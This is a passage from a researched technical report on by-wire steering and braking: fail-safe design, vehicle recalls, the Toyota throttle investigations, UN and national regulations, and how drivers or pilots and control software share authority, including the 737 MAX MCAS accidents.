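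| Volvo plug-in hybrids and electric cars, 2025 | About 11,500 in the United States | Software could disable the brakes after at least 100 seconds of coasting downhill in certain modes | One | New software | No |
| Ford and Lincoln pickups and SUVs, 2025 | About 312,000 in the United States | A software fault in the electronic booster could end the brake assistance | Ford knew of none | New software | Yes, with more effort |

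The BMW recall was by far the largest and contributed to a cut in the company's profit forecast, but the affected cars kept usable brakes. Volvo's much smaller recall was more serious for drivers. NHTSA warned Volvo owners not to use the strongest regenerative setting in the hybrids, or one-pedal driving in the electric cars, until they had the new software.

The design of electrohydraulic brakes is a likely explanation. The push-through opens when the valves lose power or when the computer releases them. If the computer still has power and has not detected a fault, it can keep the valves shut, so the driver's foot presses only on the simulator. Software in the Infinitis recalled in 2013 could hold back the mechanical fallback in much the same way.

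In the 2010 Prius fault, the electronics also kept working, and they still passed on the driver's request, but a driver who held the pedal steady felt the car surge forward for a moment. The 2013 fault showed that parts added for electronic braking can damage the fallback by letting gas into the brake fluid, because gas compresses under pressure that should go to the brakes.

Mechanical brake parts fail too. In June 2025 Honda recalled about 259,000 vehicles in the United States because a pin could come loose and let the brake pedal shift out of position. UNECE's rule treats a pedal as not liable to break if it is amply strong and easy to maintain. A faulty pedal would disable any of the three designs, though American regulators have proposed allowing cars without brake pedals.

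### Toyota's throttle and the NASA study

An electronic throttle has two sensors on the accelerator pedal, a computer and a motor that opens a valve to admit air to the engine. Two more sensors measure the valve's position. If the signals disagree, the computer limits the engine's power. If the motor loses power, springs return the valve to a nearly closed position. The throttle is therefore fail-safe as long as the electronics detect the fault.

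In August 2009 a Lexus crashed near San Diego and killed the four people inside after a floor mat trapped its accelerator pedal. Toyota then recalled millions of vehicles whose pedals could stick or get trapped by mats. These mechanical faults did not explain every report of unintended acceleration, and critics suspected the electronic throttle.

NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. Over about ten months, its engineers tested cars and components, exposed vehicles to strong electromagnetic fields and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. They reported in February 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that could produce the large throttle openings described in the high-speed cases.

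NASA identified a possible way for two faults together to open the throttle dangerously. The computer compared the pedal's two sensor signals, but particular short circuits could make false signals look like a real command. In a pedal from a car whose owner had complained, NASA found that a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that grows from tin plating, had connected the two sensor circuits. That car had accelerated jerkily but not out of control. A dangerous throttle opening would have needed a second fault with a suitable electrical resistance, and warranty records contained little evidence of such pairs of faults. NASA warned that its failure to find an electronic cause did not prove that none existed.

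### What the experts alleged in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry when the car failed to slow and hit an embankment. Bookout was badly hurt, and the passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. In October 2013, a jury held Toyota responsible, awarded $3 million and found that the company had acted with reckless disregard. The parties settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

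Michael Barr, a software specialist who testified for the plaintiffs, had examined Toyota's source code. Barr's argument ran as follows:

- A single corrupted bit in memory could stop one software task, known in court as "Task X".
- This task calculated the throttle opening and also ran several of the safety checks.
- The throttle could then stay open while the car's other programs continued.
- The watchdog, a timer meant to restart a computer that has stalled, might not notice that this one task had stopped.

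Barr's team produced the effect in test cars by disabling the task. Another safety check could cut the engine's power. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check would not act until they released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University criticized how Toyota developed the software, including its use of more than 10,000 global variables, which many parts of a program can change. Barr also testified that NASA had believed the main computer's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but that the memory in the 2005 Camry could not. If he was right, NASA had underestimated one way the system could fail.

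Toyota denied that its software had caused the crash and argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs pointed to a long skid mark, which they attributed to the parking brake. No one recovered a corrupted bit from the wreck, and a restart would have erased one. Barr and Koopman made a strong case that the software was badly designed and that corrupted memory could open the throttle, but they could not show that this had happened in that Camry. How often it might happen on the road remains unknown, since neither they nor NASA established a rate.

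### The evidence for pedal error

A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake will press harder when the car surges, and may sincerely report that the brakes failed. In the 1980s Audi faced a wave of such reports about the 5000, which had a mechanical throttle, so an electronic throttle could not have been the cause. A 1989 government study concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal in most sudden-acceleration cases where investigators could find no fault in the car.

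In 2010 NHTSA examined the data recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration. Thirty-five showed no braking, and others showed only partial or late braking. The recorders took their readings from the cars' own electronics, so their data is not fully independent evidence, but a software fault would have to account for both an open throttle and a missing brake signal.

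NHTSA later estimated that pedal errors cause about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States. At that rate, some would happen in Toyotas even if the throttle software were perfect, and publicity about the recalls probably prompted more owners to report them. Pedal error is therefore the best explanation for most of the complaints. Trapped and sticking pedals account for others, including the San Diego deaths. The electronics may have caused a few, though no investigation has confirmed such a case.

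### Brakes against an open throttle

The Camry's hydraulic brakes did not depend on the throttle computer, and they could usually overpower the engine. *Car and Driver* tested a V6 Camry at 70 mph with the throttle fully open. Firm braking stopped it in 190 feet (58 metres), only 16 feet more than with the throttle closed.

That result depends on the booster. An engine at full throttle produces little vacuum, so a driver who pumps the pedal can use up the reserve and lose the assistance. Suppose a 1,600-kilogram car is travelling at 100 km/h and its engine delivers 100 kilowatts to the wheels. The engine pushes the car forward with

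100,000 / 27.8 ≈ 3,600 newtons

which is enough to accelerate it at about 2.2 m/s². Brakes that provide only the minimum 2.44 m/s² would barely slow the car, and in a lower gear the engine could push harder still.

A brake-throttle override cuts the engine's power when the computer receives signals from both pedals, so the brakes don't have to work against the engine. Toyota began fitting it across its range after the recalls, and in 2012 NHTSA proposed to make it compulsory. It helps when the accelerator is trapped or sticks, but not when the driver never touches the brake, and it may not help with a software fault. Barr testified that in a later Camry Toyota had put the override in Task X, so the failure it was supposed to correct could have disabled it. That failure would not have disabled the hydraulic brakes, which were separate.

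### Which makers have electromechanical brakes

With electromechanical brakes, designers have to create that separation deliberately. Li Auto runs its steering, braking and suspension software on the same chip as its driving assistance, though in a physically isolated area. According to Liu, this lets the three systems act together and cuts the delay from more than 100 milliseconds to less than 30. Sharing a chip could also let one fault affect all three, unless the pedal signal has another route to the wheel motors.

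Liu Furen, China R&D director at the sensor supplier 艾菲汽车, told the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 that the main challenge is to guarantee braking in all conditions without any mechanical or hydraulic backup. The company's brake-pedal sensor takes one reading using eddy currents and another using the Hall effect, so that a disturbance is less likely to corrupt both.

Li Auto appears to be the first maker to deliver series-production cars with such brakes to customers. Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto L9 Livis Edition Launches with 5nm AI Chip* (2026) dates the first deliveries of the L9 Livis to 17 May 2026 and lists the new brakes on the higher of its two trims. Liu reports more than four million test kilometres without a total failure, including tests in which engineers disconnected signals. That is about four times the distance Mercedes-Benz reports for its steering, but far too little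 to confirm the ASIL D target.

In February 2026, Chery also claimed that its Exeed EX7 would be the world's first mass-produced car with these brakes, according to Internet Info Agency, and promised a debut in the first quarter.

In *The New Standard Begins* (May 2026), the Italian supplier Brembo announced that its Sensify system had entered production as standard equipment for an unnamed global carmaker, and that it expected to equip hundreds of thousands of vehicles a year. Brembo says Sensify "was born as a fluid-free architecture", but Vehicle Service Pros' *Brembo's Sensify Enters Large-Scale Series Production* mentions hydraulic actuation as an option, so the production version may still contain fluid.

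| Company | Type of brake | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto, L9 Livis | Electromechanical at all four wheels | Deliveries since May 2026 |
| Chery, Exeed EX7 | Electromechanical | Debut announced for early 2026 |
| Brembo, for an unnamed carmaker | Sensify, possibly with fluid | In series production by May 2026 |
| ZF, for an unnamed carmaker | Hydraulic at the front, electromechanical at the rear | Order announced in January 2025 |
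| Nexteer | Electromechanical | Ready for market in 2026; no car named |
| Aumovio, for a Chinese carmaker | Electrohydraulic | Production due by the end of 2027 |

S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* reports that Nexteer announced it had finished development and validation. Aumovio, which was Continental's automotive division until 2025, still uses brake fluid. Its new system is more compact and distributes the braking hardware around the car, according to Gasgoo's *AUMOVIO Secures First Production Order for New Braking System* (2026). The first customer is a leading carmaker in China, where the rules would already allow a brake without fluid.

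## Rules for driven vehicles with no mechanical link

UN Regulation 79, the steering rule that 50 governments and other parties apply, originally assumed that every car had a steering shaft. UN/ECE explains in the 2005 version that a mechanical link, "if amply dimensioned, has been regarded as not being liable to failure". Regulators could therefore require the link and check that it was strong enough. For a car without one, they have to decide which faults might occur and what the car must still be able to do after each.

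### How the UN dropped the compulsory link

An informal group of experts on electronic steering drafted the change for the UN's working party on brakes. Experts from the United Kingdom, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany revised the group's text at a meeting, working from a British paper. UNECE's *Proposal for Draft 02 Series of Amendments to Regulation No. 79* (2002), the revised text, already contained the sentence that permits steering with no "positive mechanical connection". The working party later adopted an amended version, and the change was in force by April 2005.

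The 2005 text allows steering with no mechanical link, but it keeps the older rule that testers do not have to consider a break in the steering wheel, the road wheels or the mechanical parts between them. Those parts must be amply sized, easy to reach for maintenance and as safe as other essential components, such as the brakes. If a break would probably make the driver lose control, the part must also be made of metal or an equivalent material. The exemption also covers steer-by-wire cars, which still have a rack and rods, so faults like the corroded rack bolts in Volkswagen's 2026 recall can go untested.

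The regulation restricted automatic steering more tightly than the removal of the steering shaft. A car could steer by wire at any speed, but a function that steered continuously for the driver was limited to 10 km/h and had to switch off above 12 km/h. The regulation also excluded systems that take steering commands from outside the vehicle.

### What the car must do after a fault

The 2005 text has separate requirements for full-power steering, the class that includes steer-by-wire with no backup shaft.

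| What fails | What the car must still do |
|---|---|
| Part of the path that carries the steering signal | Steer as well as a car with no fault |
| The energy source for that signal path | Complete at least 24 figures of eight, steering as well as a car with no fault |
| Part of the path that carries power to the wheels | Hold its steering angle at the moment of failure, and meet the looser limits for a faulty car after at least 25 figures of eight |
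| An energy source shared with the brakes | Give steering priority, and still reach normal braking performance the next time the driver brakes |

Under both the normal and the looser limits on steering force and turning radius described earlier, a passenger car has four seconds to reach the required turn. In a by-wire car, the motor at the steering wheel determines how much effort the driver needs, so that effort might stay the same after a fault. It is harder to get the road wheels to the right angle in time.

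In a car with power-assisted steering, heavier steering counts as a warning, but the driver of a by-wire car may feel nothing when the steering fails. The regulation therefore requires a red signal for a failure in the main steering and, where applicable, a yellow signal for a less serious defect that the electronics detect. Both signals must light when the driver switches the car on, and they may go out only after the steering system has completed its self-check. If a fault appears only while the car is moving, the car must store it and display it at the next start.

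A car showing a red warning must not be able to keep driving above 10 km/h indefinitely. This rule applies only to full-power steering, so it would not cover a car with a backup steering column, such as the Infiniti Q50. The Q50s that Infiniti recalled in 2016 could start driving with a warning lamp lit and the steering off-centre.

Like the UN braking rule, the regulation assumes no more than one failure at a time. A short circuit that disables two channels is arguably one failure, so the car would have to survive it, but the test does not cover two unrelated faults. Makers must also explain their redundancy, warnings and fail-safe procedures to the approval authority. The authority discusses these files in confidence, which is partly why the public knows so little about what some production cars do after a second fault.

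### Thirty-six minutes or ninety seconds

The figures of eight test the energy reserve. Each loop is 40 metres across, so one figure measures

2 × π × 40 ≈ 251 metres

and 24 of them come to about 6 kilometres. At 10 km/h that takes 36 minutes. The 25 figures in the other test take nearly 38 minutes.

The car starts the test with only the stored energy it has left when the warning appears. For electrically powered steering, the maker has to document the worst case, including the effects of temperature and ageing on the battery. If the steering and its computers draw an average of 200 watts, they use 120 watt-hours in 36 minutes. If cold reduces the battery's capacity by 30% and ageing reduces the remainder by 30%, the battery has to hold about 245 watt-hours when new and warm. It has to hold more if some of that energy is already used when the warning appears. The tests also have to include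 the electrical load of other essential systems on the same supply, such as the lights, wipers and brakes.

The 2017 version of Regulation 79 still included these tests. *UN R79* (2025), an account of the June 2025 amendments from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, mentions no change to them.

China's new steering standard, GB 17675-2025, allows an alternative test of 18 lane changes in 90 seconds at 20 km/h. The car covers 500 metres, a twelfth of the distance in the UN test. At the same 200 watts, the test would use 5 watt-hours.

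But the lane changes make the steering work harder while they last. In a car with 3 metres between its axles, changing between 3.5-metre lanes every five seconds means turning the road wheels about 5 degrees one way and then 5 degrees the other. Over the whole test, the wheels turn through roughly 350 degrees, or 4 degrees per second. In the figures of eight, they turn through about 800 degrees, but at less than half a degree per second, because they swing from 8.5 degrees left to 8.5 degrees right, or back, only once every 45 seconds. A weak battery that can supply a small current for half an hour might still fail when the motor has to move quickly.

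The Chinese alternative suits a driver who sees a warning in traffic, crosses to the hard shoulder and stops. Braking gently from 120 km/h, at 1.5 m/s², takes about 22 seconds, so 90 seconds leaves time to find a gap in the traffic. The UN test suits a driver who has to drive slowly for several kilometres because there is nowhere to stop, for example in a long tunnel or on a bridge with no shoulder.

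The Chinese alternative is therefore a weaker test of stored energy, even if the motor draws several times as much power during the lane changes. But it is a better test of the emergency most drivers would face. A car could pass either test and fail the other, so requiring both would give drivers more protection. Both take place at low speed, so neither shows how the car handles at 120 km/h as its electronics switch to the reserve.

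GB 17675-2025 removed China's requirement for a mechanical steering linkage from 1 July 2026. NIO's ET9 had won approval in November 2024, so some route to sale evidently existed earlier. The trade site ChinaEVHome credits NIO, which already sells steer-by-wire cars, with leading the new standard's implementation. Such companies understand the technology best, but they also save money if less backup is required.

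### The steering amendments of 2025 and 2026

Industry also started the latest changes to the UN rule. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, and OICA, the international carmakers' association, submitted a proposal on steer-by-wire in April 2024. It grew out of talks on electric brakes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2024). The two groups revised the proposal in November 2024 and January 2025. The working party, by then called GRVA, combined it with a British paper that tidied the wording on what steering systems do after the driver restarts the car.

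In June 2025 governments adopted the result as supplements to two versions of Regulation 79. All 35 parties present voted for the supplement to the newer version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the supplements are meant to clarify the provisions for full-power steering. Earlier that month OICA had asked for transitional provisions, which usually give makers time to adapt. GRVA could not add them, for administrative reasons, but agreed to discuss the question again in September.

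In January 2026, South Korea pointed out that measurements of steering effort after a failure depend on the temperature of the power-steering oil, especially in heavy trucks and buses. It proposed letting makers request up to ten figures of eight with the steering intact before the measurement, to stabilize the temperature. Other experts preferred to define the test conditions more fully. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the version that GRVA approved in May sets an air temperature of 0 to 45°C, unless the maker requests an exception and the test laboratory agrees. Makers can still request the warm-up, which is now at least ten figures of eight, or about 15 minutes of driving.

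This makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, but it also makes the test less like a cold start. The software error behind Infiniti's 2013 recall could cut off current to the steering motors in freezing weather, so a test at 20°C would have missed it.

China found a wrong cross-reference in the paragraph on signal failures. The 2005 text exempts "those parts listed in paragraph 5.1.4", but that paragraph lists no parts. China proposed citing paragraph 5.3.1.1 instead, which covers the mechanical parts presumed not to break. Until then, a maker might have had to ask the approval authority what the exemption covered. The error had been in the text for at least 21 years, probably because so few cars had full-power steering.

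GRVA included China's correction in the Korean amendment and submitted it for a vote in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2026). The amended paragraph keeps the 2005 requirement that a car with a fault in its signal path steer as well as an intact one.

In April 2026, France proposed that the brake and steering rules cover software more explicitly. Manufacturers would have to tell test laboratories which hardware and software affect performance, and approvals could distinguish between software for new cars and updates for cars already on the road. Infiniti's 2013 fault was in an update that dealers installed, so approval of the original design would not have caught it.

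### Brakes powered only by stored electricity

The debate about brakes took longer. In September 2020 CLEPA presented rules for electromechanical brakes, initially for trucks. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 13 and Electro-Mechanical Brakes* records the Dutch expert's objections that the draft still had to deal with batteries losing charge and capacity over time, and with temperature changes during a trip that might affect braking. In February 2021 CLEPA argued that such brakes would suit hybrid and electric vehicles, but accepted that the requirements for energy storage and periodic inspection needed more work.

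CLEPA then organized weekly meetings with other industry groups and governments, and by September 2022 it had a new draft covering battery ageing. In January 2023 the British expert supported the principle but asked for more openness about similar work on passenger cars. CLEPA replied that preparations for cars were under way and that the layouts might differ from those in trucks. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2023) reports that Germany suggested a workshop so that governments outside the weekly meetings could catch up. At the workshop in March, participants decided to settle the principles before the definitions and proposed a special group to speed up the work.

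The group, under a British chair, reported in September 2023. It asked governments to consider three features of the new brakes, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13*:

- The system might deduce how much energy is available for braking instead of measuring it.
- It might have no reserve kept solely for the brakes.
- Several vehicle systems might draw on the same reserve.

A car can measure a battery's voltage and current directly, but it has to estimate how much energy the battery can still deliver. If that estimate is wrong, the driver may get no warning before the brakes weaken. Several delegations said they might accept an estimate if the maker had validated it robustly. They also wanted to limit the use of the reserve by systems that do not affect safety, so that a seat heater, for example, could not drain the energy needed for an emergency stop.

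Delegations also asked what would happen if steering and braking shared one energy reserve. Under Regulation 79, steering has priority when a shared source fails, but if an evasive manoeuvre uses up the reserve, the car has no energy left for braking. The maker therefore has to size a shared reserve for both tasks at once.

GRVA supported the group's approach, and governments adopted the amendment to Regulation 13, the rule for heavy vehicles, by 37 votes to none. The amendment covers brakes in which stored electricity carries the driver's command and supplies the force. The final text drew partly on a British proposal to align the rule's requirements for electronic control systems with those for steering.

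Despite the United Kingdom's concern about passenger cars, governments adopted a matching amendment to Regulation 13-H, the rule for cars, so the two rules did not stay different. According to UNECE, the amendment entered into force on 12 June 2025. The earlier version already allowed brakes that depended on stored energy if they had two independent reserves. The new version deals specifically with electrical storage.

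### How inspectors can test by-wire systems

A car that passes every test when new may still have a weak battery or a worn actuator ten years later. The 2005 steering rule calls for steering that an inspector can check, as far as practicable, with common instruments and without taking it apart. Makers must also provide a simple way to verify that the electronics work, and supply any special information free of charge. They must either protect this check against simple modifications, such as rewiring a warning lamp to stay off, or provide a second check.

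Brakes raised a harder problem for inspectors. An inspector drives the wheels onto powered rollers and measures the braking force. An unladen truck's wheels often lock before the brakes reach full force, so the inspector cannot measure the maximum directly. With air brakes, the inspector can measure the pressure in the system and look up the force it should produce. Electromechanical brakes have no such pressure to measure, so this method does not work on them.

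CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection organizations, proposed an electrical equivalent. Makers would declare reference forces for each axle, and the vehicle would display how much braking its computer was demanding. Suppose the computer demands 30% of full braking, for which the reference force on one axle is 12,000 newtons. If the rollers measure 9,000, the brakes are delivering three-quarters of the force they should. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Periodical technical inspection test of heavy-duty vehicle brake systems*, inspectors could read the demand through the vehicle's diagnostic socket, or measure the voltage or power at the brake actuators. CITA wanted read-only access so that hackers could not use the connection to operate the brakes.

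OICA objected in September 2024. Its representative asked why the industry should harmonize its communication standards to benefit some tool companies in a limited number of countries, and pointed out that some countries did not use reference forces at all. Germany backed the diagnostic socket as a quick fix. Denmark asked whether EU law required the equipment, and Spain defended the need for reference values. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom wanted the talks to continue without delay.

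A year later CITA, OICA and CLEPA submitted a joint text. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13 and 13-H* (2025) describes an electronic interface that lets an external device read the demand in real time, with a transition period of 24 months. Governments have since adopted supplements providing for the real-time readings inspectors wanted, in trucks and, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13-H* (2025) reports, in cars. CITA's alternative of measuring voltage at the actuators does not appear in the published summaries.

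An inspector can use the reading to find a weak brake, but the demand figure comes from the vehicle's own electronics, so half of the comparison depends on the system under test. The roller test also uses the normal power supply, so a car with a dead reserve battery could pass unless its self-test had detected the fault and lit a warning.

An EU proposal on roadworthiness testing, available from eu.dk, the Danish parliament's site on EU affairs, would have inspectors check that electronically controlled parts such as actuators respond correctly and at the right time. In a steer-by-wire car, this check could reveal a slow motor. To test the backup as well, inspectors would need a safe way to switch off one channel or one power supply, which the carmaker would have to build in.

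### Australia, New Zealand and the United States

*Australian Design Rule 90/00* (Department of Infrastructure, Regional Development and Cities, 2018) states the basic duty more briefly than the UN rule. It says that the failure of a non-mechanical part of the steering "must not prevent effective steering". It also requires warning signals and reproduces the UN text in an appendix. The phrase "effective steering" covers faults that nobody thought to list, which the UN tests can miss, but unlike those tests it sets no exact pass marks for a laboratory to measure against.

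New Zealand changed its entry inspections in November 2025. According to NZTA's vehicle inspection manual, *VIRM* (2025), a steer-by-wire vehicle does not need an additional means of steering if it meets Regulation 79 or an older European directive.

No US rule requires a steering shaft or sets how a passenger car must steer after a fault. The US standards on steering columns deal with crashes. Standard 203 limits how hard the steering wheel may hit the driver's chest, and Standard 204 limits how far the column may move backwards in a frontal collision. Makers certify their own cars, so Tesla could sell the Cybertruck without showing any authority that the truck could complete a figure of eight on its reserve battery.

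American brake rules are much more specific. Standard 135, for cars and other light vehicles, requires a service brake that the driver operates by foot. It sets the same stopping distances from 100 km/h as the UN rule, both for a working car and for one with specified failures. For electric brakes, it requires a warning if the power source fails or the battery falls below a level that the maker sets. A motor may apply the parking brake, but only mechanical means may hold it on. None of these rules requires a hydraulic push-through in the service brake.

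NHTSA can still act against dangerous steering because a maker must recall a car with a safety defect even if it meets every standard. Both Infiniti recalls were made on this basis. But a recall begins only after someone has found the fault, in a test or on the road. Type approval requires the maker to demonstrate how the car behaves in at least some failures before selling the first one. Adding this requirement to American law would be useful, especially for the energy reserve, which a laboratory can test in less than an hour. It would be less useful against rare software errors, which a figure-of-eight or lane-change test is unlikely to trigger.

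## When the driver or pilot and the computer disagree

Most tests in UN Regulation 79 deal with failed parts, but a driver and a computer can give conflicting commands even when nothing is broken, for example if the driver swerves around a pothole that the lane-keeping system has not detected. The software then has to choose between the commands or combine them, which engineers call arbitration.

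### How software decides who is steering

In a car with a steering column, a sensor measures the torque from the driver's hands. If the torque exceeds a threshold for long enough, the software treats it as a decision to take over. If the threshold is too low, a bump or a resting hand can switch the assistance off by accident. If it is too high, the driver has to push hard against the motor to take over.

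Pressing the brake pedal usually pushes fluid to the brakes and triggers a signal that cancels cruise control. If the signal fails, the car still brakes, though the cruise control may work against the brakes. In a car with fluid-free brakes, the pedal produces only signals, so a fault in its sensors or software could prevent both braking and the cancellation of cruise control.

A steering column gives the driver a similar second path. Suppose a limiter holds the lane-keeping motor to the equivalent of 6 newton-metres at the steering wheel. A driver who applies 9 newton-metres, or about 50 newtons at the rim, will overpower the motor even if the software never detects the override.

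Without a column, the driver's force only matters as a measurement. A simple way to combine the two commands is

δ = a·δ_driver + (1 − a)·δ_computer

where δ is the angle of the road wheels and *a* is the driver's share of the control, from 0 to 1. At *a* = 0, the driver can turn the steering wheel to its end stop without affecting the car. An equal split can be worse than either command alone. If the driver steers 3 degrees left around an obstacle and the computer steers 3 degrees right, the average is zero and the car drives straight into it. Airbus has the same problem with two pilots, because its computers add their stick movements together, so each stick has a button that gives one pilot priority.

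Handing control back to the driver is also harder without a steering column. Suppose the software is steering a steer-by-wire car around a motorway bend with a radius of 800 metres while the steering wheel stays centred. With the dimensions and 14:1 ratio used earlier, the bend requires only 3 degrees at the steering wheel. But if the software switched immediately to the driver's centred wheel at 30 metres per second, the car would go straight on and leave its lane in little more than a second. The software therefore has to line up the steering wheel with the road wheels first or change over gradually, and a gradual change delays the driver's command.

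### Override clauses in the UN rules

The principle in UN/ECE's Regulation 79 that a driver can always override steering assistance "by deliberate action" does not specify how software should recognize such an action. A later UNECE amendment requires that the driver be able to override the emergency steering function with no more than 50 newtons of force, a third of what the original regulation allowed for ordinary steering.

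UNECE has separate regulations for driver assistance and automated lane keeping. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive within a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h without driver input until they signal the driver to take over.

| Driver's action | Regulation 171, driver assistance | Regulation 157, automated lane keeping |
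|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides the system, with at most 50 newtons of effort | Overrides the system above a threshold of force and duration, which varies with the driver's attentiveness |
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides the speed control, which resumes only after a separate action by the driver | Overrides the speed control and starts a request to take over |
| Accelerating | Overrides the speed control, which resumes afterwards | May override the speed control, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements |
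| An input that would cause a collision | The override clauses give no permission to suppress it | The system may reduce or suppress it |

Regulation 157 sets no maximum for the steering input needed to override the system, so manufacturers have to justify their threshold to the test laboratory. The system counts drivers as attentive if, for example, they are looking mainly at the road ahead. If a driver brakes without holding the steering wheel, the system stays on so that the car is still being steered.

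The introduction to Regulation 157 says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules contain exceptions. The system may suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision. The regulation defines an imminent risk as one that would take braking of at least 5 m/s² to avoid. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk has passed.

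These exceptions are reasonable if the sensors are right, because a driver who has been reading may look up, panic and swerve into a car in the next lane, or press the wrong pedal. But if the system mistakes a shadow for a car, it may block a correct swerve. The driver can still push against the motor in a car with a steering column, but in a steer-by-wire car the same clause allows the software to ignore the driver's input completely.

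If an override works only when the computer recognises the driver's action, that action also needs to be clear. In some remote parking systems, the driver stands outside and the car follows the driver's position and movement. A correction to Regulation 79 proposed in 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require that drivers can switch these systems off by a "simple and obvious action that will be recognised by the system". In May 2026 France proposed that manufacturers give test laboratories a way to identify exactly when any system intervenes, including the delay before the intervention appears on a screen. Testers need this information to tell whether the driver or the computer acted first.

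### Airbus limits and Boeing limits

Airliner manufacturers had to decide much earlier whether the pilot or the computer has final authority. In normal law, an Airbus pilot cannot exceed the limits on load, bank and pitch by pulling or pushing harder. On the fly-by-wire Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but the pilot can exceed it by using more force. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the system turns the control wheel back towards level, and a pilot who wants a steeper turn has to hold the wheel against that force.

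The strongest argument for Airbus's approach is an emergency that leaves no time for fine judgment. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will fly close to the steepest climb the wings can provide without stalling. In January 2009 an A320 lost both engines over New York and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that the protections had let the captain pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. But it found that another part of the software had softened his nose-up commands just before the aircraft hit the water.

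The strongest argument for Boeing's approach is an emergency in which damaging the aircraft is the smaller danger. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet above the Pacific. The crew pulled out of the dive at up to about 5 g, which tore off parts of the tail, but everyone survived. An Airbus in normal law would have limited the pull to 2.5 g. Airbus's supporters can reply that its bank protection would probably have prevented the roll. The 747 had conventional controls, so the case supports Boeing's principle but does not test its fly-by-wire system.

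The case for Boeing's approach is stronger when sensor data is false. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers acted against a stall that was not happening, and the pilot's stick had no immediate effect. In November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao descended about 4,000 feet after two of its angle-of-attack sensors froze. The crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back, but they could not remove the nose-down command until they switched off an air-data unit, which put the aircraft into a simpler control law.

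Airbus crews can override the computer, but they do it with a switch on a panel rather than extra force on the stick. Using the switch takes knowledge and time, and the Lufthansa crew had both at 27,000 feet. The accident record does not show which approach is safer overall. Pilots probably make handling errors more often than several sensors fail together. That favours firm limits, provided the crew can remove them quickly when the data is wrong.

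### The 737 MAX accidents

The Boeing 737 MAX has mechanical links that most newer airliners lack. Cables run from the control columns to the hydraulic units that move the elevators. Pilots can also move the horizontal stabilizer using only their own strength, by turning two wheels beside their seats that connect to it through another cable. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of these aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly moved the stabilizer against the pilots' commands.

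The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer to lower the nose, but only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. The stabilizer is much larger than the elevators, so if it moves far enough, pulling the column back can no longer hold the nose up.

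All MAX aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), this went against long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have shown that something was wrong.

#### Lion Air Flight 610

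On the Lion Air aircraft, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The false reading set off the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the captain's column, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for 10 seconds.

The pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. According to the NTSB, it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command until the last few, which they did not fully reverse, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

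A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several automatic commands, the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. The captain turned the motor back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and disconnected the motor again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely, so the mechanical fallback worked when used early enough.

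#### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive that told crews how to deal with a runaway stabilizer. Four months later the Ethiopian crew did use the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying too fast.

Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees more than the right's. The sensor's manufacturer concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off its vane. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, by the French investigators at BEA, gives the stabilizer's position before MCAS acted as 4.6 trim units. A lower number means more nose-down.

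| Automatic command | The crew's response | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First, lasting 9 seconds | 2 seconds of nose-up trim | 2.1 units |
| Second | 9 seconds of nose-up trim, then the cut-out switches | 2.3 units |
| Third | None needed, because the motor was off | 2.3 units |
| Fourth, after the motor came back on, lasting about 5 seconds | Pulled the columns with a force of up to 110 pounds | 1.0 unit |

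On earlier 737s, one cut-out switch disconnected the automatic trim commands and another disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could stop the automatic commands and still trim with the motor. On the MAX, either switch stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The crew therefore had to move the stabilizer back with the hand wheel while the captain pulled on the column with about 80 pounds (356 newtons) of force, seven times the limit for overriding a car's steering assistance.

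The aircraft's speed made the wheel harder to turn. The captain had selected 238 knots, but the engines stayed at take-off thrust and the aircraft reached 360 to 375. Aerodynamic force rises with the square of speed, so at 375 knots the same surfaces at the same angles carry

(375 / 238)² ≈ 2.5

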